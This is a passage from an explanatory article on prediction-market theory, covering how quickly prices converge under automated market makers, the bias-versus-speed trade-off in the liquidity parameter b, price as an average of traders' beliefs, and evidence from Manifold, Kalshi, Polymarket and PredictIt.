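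Frongillo and Reid write the geometric rate as O(2⁻ᵗ) for all connected networks, but the base cannot always be 2. If a market maker serves ten traders, each equally likely to come next, the chance that a particular trader has not yet had a turn after t rounds is 0.9ᵗ, and some surplus usually remains until that trader arrives. After 20 rounds the chance is still 12%, while 2⁻²⁰ is about one in a million. In *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017), Dudík, Rogers and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, as an upper bound of the form γᵗ.

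Trading also converges at similar rates when the trades are far from optimal. If each trade captures only a fraction ε of the surplus available to the group, the bounds become O(1/(εt)) and O((1 − εμ)ᵗ), where μ measures the strength of the convexity, so traders who find half of the possible gain need roughly twice as many rounds. The result covers traders who miscalculate but still improve their position, though not traders whose mistakes increase the total risk.

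### Star, complete graph, cycle and path

A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the 2015 paper, complained that the constant R concealed a lot of detail. For agents who trade in pairs, the 2014 preprint makes the role of the network explicit: the bound is proportional to |E|/λ₂. Here |E| is the number of pairs who can trade, and λ₂ is the network's algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records who is linked to whom. It is zero if the network falls into separate pieces and small if only a few links hold it together. For ten agents, the formula gives:

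| Network | Pairs who can trade | λ₂ | Pairs divided by λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (anyone trades with anyone) | 45 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Star (one agent trades with all the others) | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Cycle (agents in a ring) | 10 | 0.38 | 26 |
| Path (agents in a line) | 9 | 0.098 | 92 |

The star does well for a network with so few links. Its bound is exactly twice that of the complete network for any number of agents, whereas the bounds for the cycle and the path grow roughly with the cube of that number. Larger groups also lower the bound, which falls to about 1.1 if five of the ten agents, chosen at random, meet in each round.

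These are upper bounds, so a network with a worse bound may not be slower in practice. For the star and the complete network, however, Frongillo and Reid's simulations closely matched the theory. Across 30 simulated markets, the star needed just under twice as many rounds as the complete network. This comparison counts trades rather than elapsed time. In a decentralized market, several pairs could trade at once, which would widen the gap, but a real market maker saves people the trouble of finding a partner.

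The preprint also reports who gained from trading in random networks of 200 agents, where a few agents had many links and most had few. Every agent had entropic risk and started with random holdings of three securities. Frongillo and Reid generated ten such networks and ran each ten times under two sets of rules, for up to 1,000 rounds. When linked pairs traded and split the surplus equally, well-connected agents ended with a much larger share of the gains than the 0.5% an even division would give. The advantage was far weaker when a randomly chosen agent traded with all its neighbors together, perhaps because agents with many links then had to share each surplus with many others. Pairwise trading over 1,000 rounds gives each agent only ten trades on average, so some of the advantage may come from well-connected agents getting more turns before the run ended.

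### Where the price settles

For traders with entropic risk, the resting price follows from the effective beliefs. Let θᵢ be trader i's log odds, θ₀ the log odds of the opening price and θ* those of the final price, and let the market maker be an LMSR with b = 1. Trader i stops trading when their effective log odds equal the market's, θᵢ − hᵢ/bᵢ = θ*, and so ends up with hᵢ = bᵢ(θᵢ − θ*) shares. The market's log odds have meanwhile risen by the total number of shares sold, so θ* − θ₀ = Σ bᵢ(θᵢ − θ*). Solving for θ* gives

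θ* = (θ₀ + Σ bᵢθᵢ) / (1 + Σ bᵢ).

This is the formula of Abernethy and colleagues, which Frongillo and Reid extended to traders who share any one risk measure but differ in tolerance. The market maker counts as a third trader who believes the opening price. In the two-trader example, the log odds are 0 for the opening price, 0.405 for the belief of 0.6 and 2.197 for the belief of 0.9. Their average is 0.868, which corresponds to a final price of 0.704. This is below the traders' mean belief of 0.75 because of the market maker's weight, without which the price would be 0.786.

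The market maker's weight equals its liquidity parameter. With b = 10 and the same two traders, the price would settle at only 0.554. More traders dilute the market maker's influence, as Hu and Storkey saw in their simulations. Each simulated trader formed a belief from five private observations of a yes-or-no event. With ten traders, the price settled slightly closer to 0.50 than the traders' beliefs implied. With 100 traders, the price was still fluctuating after 500 rounds, but its running average soon came close to the traders' combined belief. A large population of returning traders can therefore look much like the 2012 model's stream of new traders for a long time.

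The 2012 market with Kelly bettors averages probabilities, while this one averages log odds. The difference comes from the traders' attitude to risk and not from their repeat visits, as their demands at a fixed price π make clear:

| Trader | Shares demanded at price π |
|---|---|
| Kelly bettor with wealth W | W(p − π) / (π(1 − π)) |
| Exponential utility with tolerance b | b[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(π/(1 − π))] |

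Kelly demand is linear in the probability p, and exponential demand is linear in the log odds of p. Setting total demand to zero therefore gives a wealth-weighted average of probabilities for Kelly bettors and a tolerance-weighted average of log odds for traders with exponential utility. The formulas differ because the two kinds of trader act on their beliefs differently. If a Kelly bettor's odds for the event double, they adjust their bets to double the ratio of their wealth if it occurs to their wealth if it does not. A trader with exponential utility instead increases the difference between those two amounts by b ln 2, regardless of wealth.

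The Kelly market minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(belief, price). Apart from the market maker's own term, the exponential market minimizes the same average with the arguments reversed, KL(price, belief).

The choice of average matters most when some traders are nearly certain. In the earlier example, a fifth of the traders believe 0.95 and the rest believe 0.10. The mean belief is 0.27, and averaging the log odds with equal weights gives 0.24. If the optimists' belief rises to 0.999, the mean rises only to 0.28, but the log-odds average rises to 0.41. A Kelly bettor's wealth limits their influence however confident they are, but exponential utility sets no such limit, so a single trader who was completely certain would push the price to 0 or 1.

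## 2017 to 2025: measuring, extending and redesigning the model

Frongillo and Reid had shown how quickly the price settles, but a settled price can still be far from the truth. In 2017 Dudík and colleagues took the same trading model and split the error in a market's forecast into three parts:

true probability − current price = sampling error + market-maker bias + convergence error.

Sampling error, which arises because traders have imperfect information, is the gap between the true probability and the Walrasian equilibrium that the traders would reach without a market maker. Market-maker bias is the gap between that equilibrium and the price at which trade with the market maker stops. Convergence error is the gap between that final price and the current price.

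In the earlier example, two traders have beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6. If the true probability is 0.80, the sampling error is 0.014, because the traders would agree on 0.786 without a market maker. An LMSR with b = 1 lowers the final price to 0.704, a bias of 0.082. After the first visit, the price is 0.750, which is 0.046 above the final price. The total error at that point is 0.014 + 0.082 − 0.046 = 0.050, which in this example is smaller than the error of 0.096 when trading ends.

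Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of traders N grows, if their beliefs are independent and their errors cancel on average. The operator's choice of b affects only the other two parts.

### Why bias and speed pull in opposite directions

For a two-outcome LMSR that opens at 0.50, the bias follows from the equilibrium formula in the previous section. The final log odds are the traders' average log odds multiplied by τ/(τ + b), where τ is the traders' combined risk tolerance, so they fall short of that average by the fraction b/(τ + b). When b is small relative to τ, this fraction is about b/τ, so doubling b roughly doubles the bias. Dudík and colleagues proved that the bias is proportional to b, apart from a term of order b², for a broad class of smooth cost functions.

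A small b slows convergence because it limits how many shares change hands on each visit. In the two-trader example, the 0.9 trader eventually holds 0.96 shares if b = 0.1. But on the first visit, buying just 0.20 shares pushes the price to 0.88, where the trader stops. The 0.6 trader then brings the price down to 0.63, the 0.9 trader returns and raises it to 0.87, and so on. With a tolerance of 1 for each trader, every visit multiplies the remaining distance in log odds by 1/(1 + b):

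| b | Final price | Bias | Visits needed to cut the remaining distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.785 | 0.001 | 231 |
| 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.011 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.704 | 0.082 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.232 | 1 |

Dudík and colleagues proved a general version, in which each trade multiplies the surplus by an average factor of 1 − Θ(b). This means that when b is small, the factor is less than 1 by an amount between two constant multiples of b. Frongillo and Reid had not related this factor to b.

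Dudík and colleagues simulated ten traders, each with a risk tolerance of 1, and five securities, one per outcome. The true probability was 92% for one outcome and 2% for each of the others. The traders' beliefs were extremely noisy, with one standard deviation of error multiplying the weight on an outcome by about 150. They averaged the results over 20 random trading sequences and compared the price with the Walrasian equilibrium, a comparison that excludes sampling error.

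For an LMSR with N traders of equal tolerance 1, their theorem gives a factor of about 1 − 2b/N per trade for the surplus. With ten traders this is 1 − 0.2b, so the base-10 logarithm of the surplus should fall by 0.087b per trade, and the simulated markets matched that slope. At b = 0.1, a tenfold fall in the surplus takes about 115 trades, or 11 to 12 per trader. The surplus is proportional to the square of the price error, so a tenfold fall in the price error takes about 230 trades.

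The simulation also compared the LMSR with five separate two-outcome markets, whose prices need not sum to 1. With b adjusted to give both designs the same bias, neither should need more than about twice as many trades as the other. Keeping the prices consistent therefore helped accuracy less than one might expect, at least when each trader's own beliefs are consistent. However, the separate markets always have a larger worst-case loss.

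### Should the operator raise or lower b?

These results seem to contradict the 2012 paper, where the best fixed b for a market of t trades grows like √t. In the 2017 model, larger values of b gave lower error in short runs but higher error in long ones. Balancing the bias against the convergence error gives a best b that shrinks roughly like (log t)/t.

The disagreement comes from whether the same traders return or new ones arrive. If a fixed group keeps returning, the price eventually settles, but the market maker's opening price keeps a weight of b/(τ + b) in the final price. If every trader is new, the opening price soon loses its influence, but the price keeps fluctuating, with a variance roughly proportional to 1/b. A small b is therefore better for a fixed group, given enough time for the price to settle, while a large b or an average of many prices is better for a stream of new traders.

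The two pieces of advice are also consistent on how b should compare with the size of the crowd. To hold the bias constant, Dudík and colleagues recommend setting b in proportion to the traders' combined tolerance, a stand-in for the cash they are willing to spend. That tolerance grows in proportion to t, the number of new traders who have arrived, so a b that grows like √t is a shrinking fraction of it.

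Another attraction of a large b is that it narrows the margin of error that Freeman, Pennock and colleagues proposed in *Towards a Theory of Confidence in Market-Based Predictions* (2021). Their "$x margin" contains every probability at which someone who knew the truth could expect to earn at most $x by correcting the price. In an LMSR, that expected profit is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the price. At a price of 0.70, the $1 margin runs from about 0.63 to 0.76 if b = 100, and from about 0.68 to 0.72 if b = 1,000. But the calculation assumes a trader with unlimited money. If the real traders are few and cautious, raising b narrows the margin while moving the price further from their beliefs. Freeman and colleagues acknowledged that their measure still needed validation.

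### Traders whose caution depends on their wealth

A reviewer of the 2015 paper asked how its predictions would compare with historical prices, since all the results came from simulated markets. In their published reply, Frongillo and Reid wrote that whether the behavior model is reasonable "is really an economics question". They added that, as long as wealth stays within limits, their agents approximate the more widely accepted model of constant relative risk aversion, in which people such as Kelly bettors bet the same fraction of their wealth however rich they are. They left open whether the analysis would remain tractable under that kind of model.

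The approximation also gets worse as traders' beliefs move further from the price. At a price of 0.50, a Kelly bettor with $1 and a trader with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $1 each want 0.20 shares if they believe the probability is 0.55. If they believe it is 0.99, the Kelly bettor wants 1.96 shares and the other trader wants 4.60.

Yu and colleagues answered much of the open question. Their market maker has its own utility function and charges the lowest amount that leaves its utility no lower than at the start. The LMSR is a special case of this rule. They proved that if every trader keeps returning, in any order, trading reaches a Pareto optimal allocation, where no trader can gain unless another trader or the market maker loses. The final price depends on the traders' attitudes to risk.

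With exponential utility, the price is a geometric mean of everyone's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. This extends the average of log odds to any number of outcomes. For a particular family of risk measures, the price is a power mean, calculated by raising each trader's probability to a power r, taking a weighted average, raising the result to the power 1/r, and rescaling. Setting r = 1 gives the ordinary mean belief, and letting r approach zero gives the geometric mean. For equally weighted beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6 and no market maker, the price is 0.724 at r = 2, 0.750 at r = 1, 0.767 at r = ½ and 0.786 in the geometric case. An observer who knows only the price cannot tell which average produced it.

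Under constant relative risk aversion, the final price depends on the traders' wealth and the order in which they trade. In one example, Yu and colleagues gave two traders probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 for the first of three outcomes. The price of that outcome settled at 0.362 when the trader with the lower probability started with $12 and the other with $8. Swapping their wealth raised it to 0.444. Order hardly mattered in these runs, but it did when the traders and market maker were closer to risk-neutral. With the swapped wealth, the price then settled at 0.445 if the poorer trader went first and at 0.480 if the richer one did.

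The order of trades matters because early trades change how much wealth each person would have under each outcome, which changes what they want to buy later. Under exponential utility, gaining or losing cash doesn't affect demand, so order doesn't matter. Yu and colleagues proved that the effect of order also becomes small in large populations, if beliefs and starting wealth are independent draws from one distribution and everyone is equally likely to trade next. They simulated markets of 50 to 400 traders and compared the final prices with an approximation based only on starting wealth, beliefs and attitudes to risk. Even with 50 traders, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence was at most about 0.0001, equivalent to a difference of less than one percentage point at a price near 0.50.

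For Kelly bettors, the approximation is close to the wealth-weighted mean belief, counting the market maker's opening price as one more belief. A market to which a large group of Kelly bettors returns repeatedly therefore has roughly the same target as the 2012 model. Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem gives no rate, so it leaves open how fast the market converges with these traders.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) covers Kelly bettors who already hold bets and change their minds, in a market without a market maker. It derives the price at which their new orders balance. If the bettors' total money is scaled to 1, the formula is

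π = Σ pᵢcᵢ / (1 − Σ pᵢwᵢ),

where pᵢ is a bettor's probability, cᵢ their cash and wᵢ their shares. Rearranging gives π = Σ pᵢ(cᵢ + πwᵢ). The price is still a wealth-weighted mean belief, but each person's wealth now includes their shares at the current price. Someone whose bets have gained value therefore has more influence on the next price.

### A fee that produces gradient descent

Nueve and Waggoner changed the market maker instead of the traders. Their Smooth Quadratic Prediction Market keeps the prices of an ordinary cost function but replaces its Bregman-divergence fee with one of (L/2)‖r‖² for a bundle r, where L is a limit on how sharply the cost function curves. A risk-neutral trader with belief μ then maximizes

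(μ − π)·r − (L/2)‖r‖²,

and the best bundle is r = (μ − π)/L. The number of shares is proportional to the gap between belief and price. Adding this bundle to the share list is exactly one step of gradient descent on C(s) − μ·s, whose lowest point is where the price equals μ.

For example, an LMSR with b = 10 has a limit of L = 0.1. At a price of 0.50, a trader who believes 0.9 buys 4 shares of the first security and sells 4 of the second, which raises the price to 0.69. The trader pays $1.60, compared with $0.78 for the same bundle under the ordinary rule. Later traders with the same belief move the price to 0.77, then 0.81, then 0.84. In an ordinary LMSR, the first trader would have moved the price straight to 0.9.

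The new fee is never smaller than the old one, so for any given list of trades the market maker's worst-case loss is no larger. But the incentive is weaker, because no single trader wants to move the price all the way to their belief. Nueve and Waggoner prove that if a series of traders share one belief, the price converges to it. They bound the squared distance between price and belief by a constant divided by the number of trades. In simulations, the price also converged when traders had limited budgets, at a speed proportional to the budget.

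When traders disagree, as real traders do, Nueve and Waggoner only suggest an analysis, in which the next trader is chosen at random and the process becomes stochastic gradient descent. The suggestion is attractive because demand is proportional to μ − π. If the price has a stable long-run distribution, purchases and sales again cancel on average, so the long-run average price must equal the mean belief exactly, not just approximately as with Kelly bettors. This argument requires traders who are risk-neutral and have enough money to buy the bundle they want, since tight budgets would distort the average again.

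### Evidence from real markets

No study appears to have tested price averaging, or the predicted rates of convergence, on real trading data. The closest experiment took place on Manifold, a website whose users trade with an automated market maker in a platform currency. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 markets to a trade that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a trade that lowered it by 5, or no trade. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and again at 60 days. Other traders partly reversed the price changes, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effects were still visible at 60 days. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders, and where another forecasting site covered the same question.

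A model with a fixed group of traders predicts that a price change will only partly reverse. Someone who buys once and never returns has in effect changed the opening price, and a fraction b/(τ + b) of the change in log odds is permanent. If new traders kept arriving indefinitely, the effect would disappear. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated 11 returning traders, each with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100, facing a market maker about as deep near 0.50 as an LMSR with b = 1,000. Only about 40% of the change reversed. If each trader's tolerance equals their wealth, τ is 1,100 and the exponential formula predicts a 52% reversal.

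The experiment is inconclusive because traders may have revised their beliefs toward the new price, and many markets had little trading. Trading in the day before the intervention averaged about 25 units of the platform's currency, then worth 25 cents. Some of what looked like permanent bias may have been convergence error that remained because too few people were trading.

The largest markets, Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, use order books, which match traders' offers to buy and sell. They have no cost function and no b, so results about market-maker bias do not carry over directly. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) matched Kalshi prices during live basketball games with play-by-play data. When a benchmark estimate of a team's chance of winning changed by 10 points within a minute, the price moved by about 6.4 points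 in that minute, and much of the rest followed over the next several minutes. This measures the response to news, whereas the 2015 bounds concern traders whose beliefs stay fixed.

*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examined about 1.14 billion Polymarket transactions and found that the top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of financial participation. If Polymarket prices are wealth-weighted mean beliefs, they mostly reflect the beliefs of a small minority.

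Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found similar concentration on Kalshi before the 2024 US presidential election. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. People who traded only once put 73% of their volume on Kamala Harris, yet the market favored Donald Trump. Crane and Strumpf conclude that prediction markets "are not averaging mechanisms", although their formal model uses the dollar-weighted mean belief as its benchmark. These statements are compatible if the first means that people do not count equally. The data record trades and not beliefs, so they cannot test the benchmark. Volume is also a poor measure of weight, because people who held positions on both sides of a contract made four-fifths of the active traders'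 volume.

The exchange PredictIt limits each trader to $850 per contract. In the last month of the campaign, its average price for a Trump victory was 53%, while markets without such a cap averaged between 57% and 60%. The cap could explain the gap, since it reduces the influence of wealthy traders, but so could PredictIt's fees and different clientele.

Weighting trades by size does not always improve the forecast. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compared Kalshi prices weighted by the number of contracts with prices that counted each trade equally. In political markets, the contract-weighted prices were more often too close to 0.50, so larger trades tended to occur at less accurate prices. The difference was much smaller for political markets on Polymarket and for sports on Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi's most active traders had the highest returns in 2024. Both findings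 can be true because the most frequent traders may not be the ones who place the largest individual orders.

A larger crowd does not correct a mistake its members share. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that Manifold prices overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, although the site's prices are generally well calibrated. Dudík and colleagues would count this bias as sampling error, but it would not shrink like 1/√N as the number of traders, N, grows, because their result assumes that traders' errors are independent and cancel on average.
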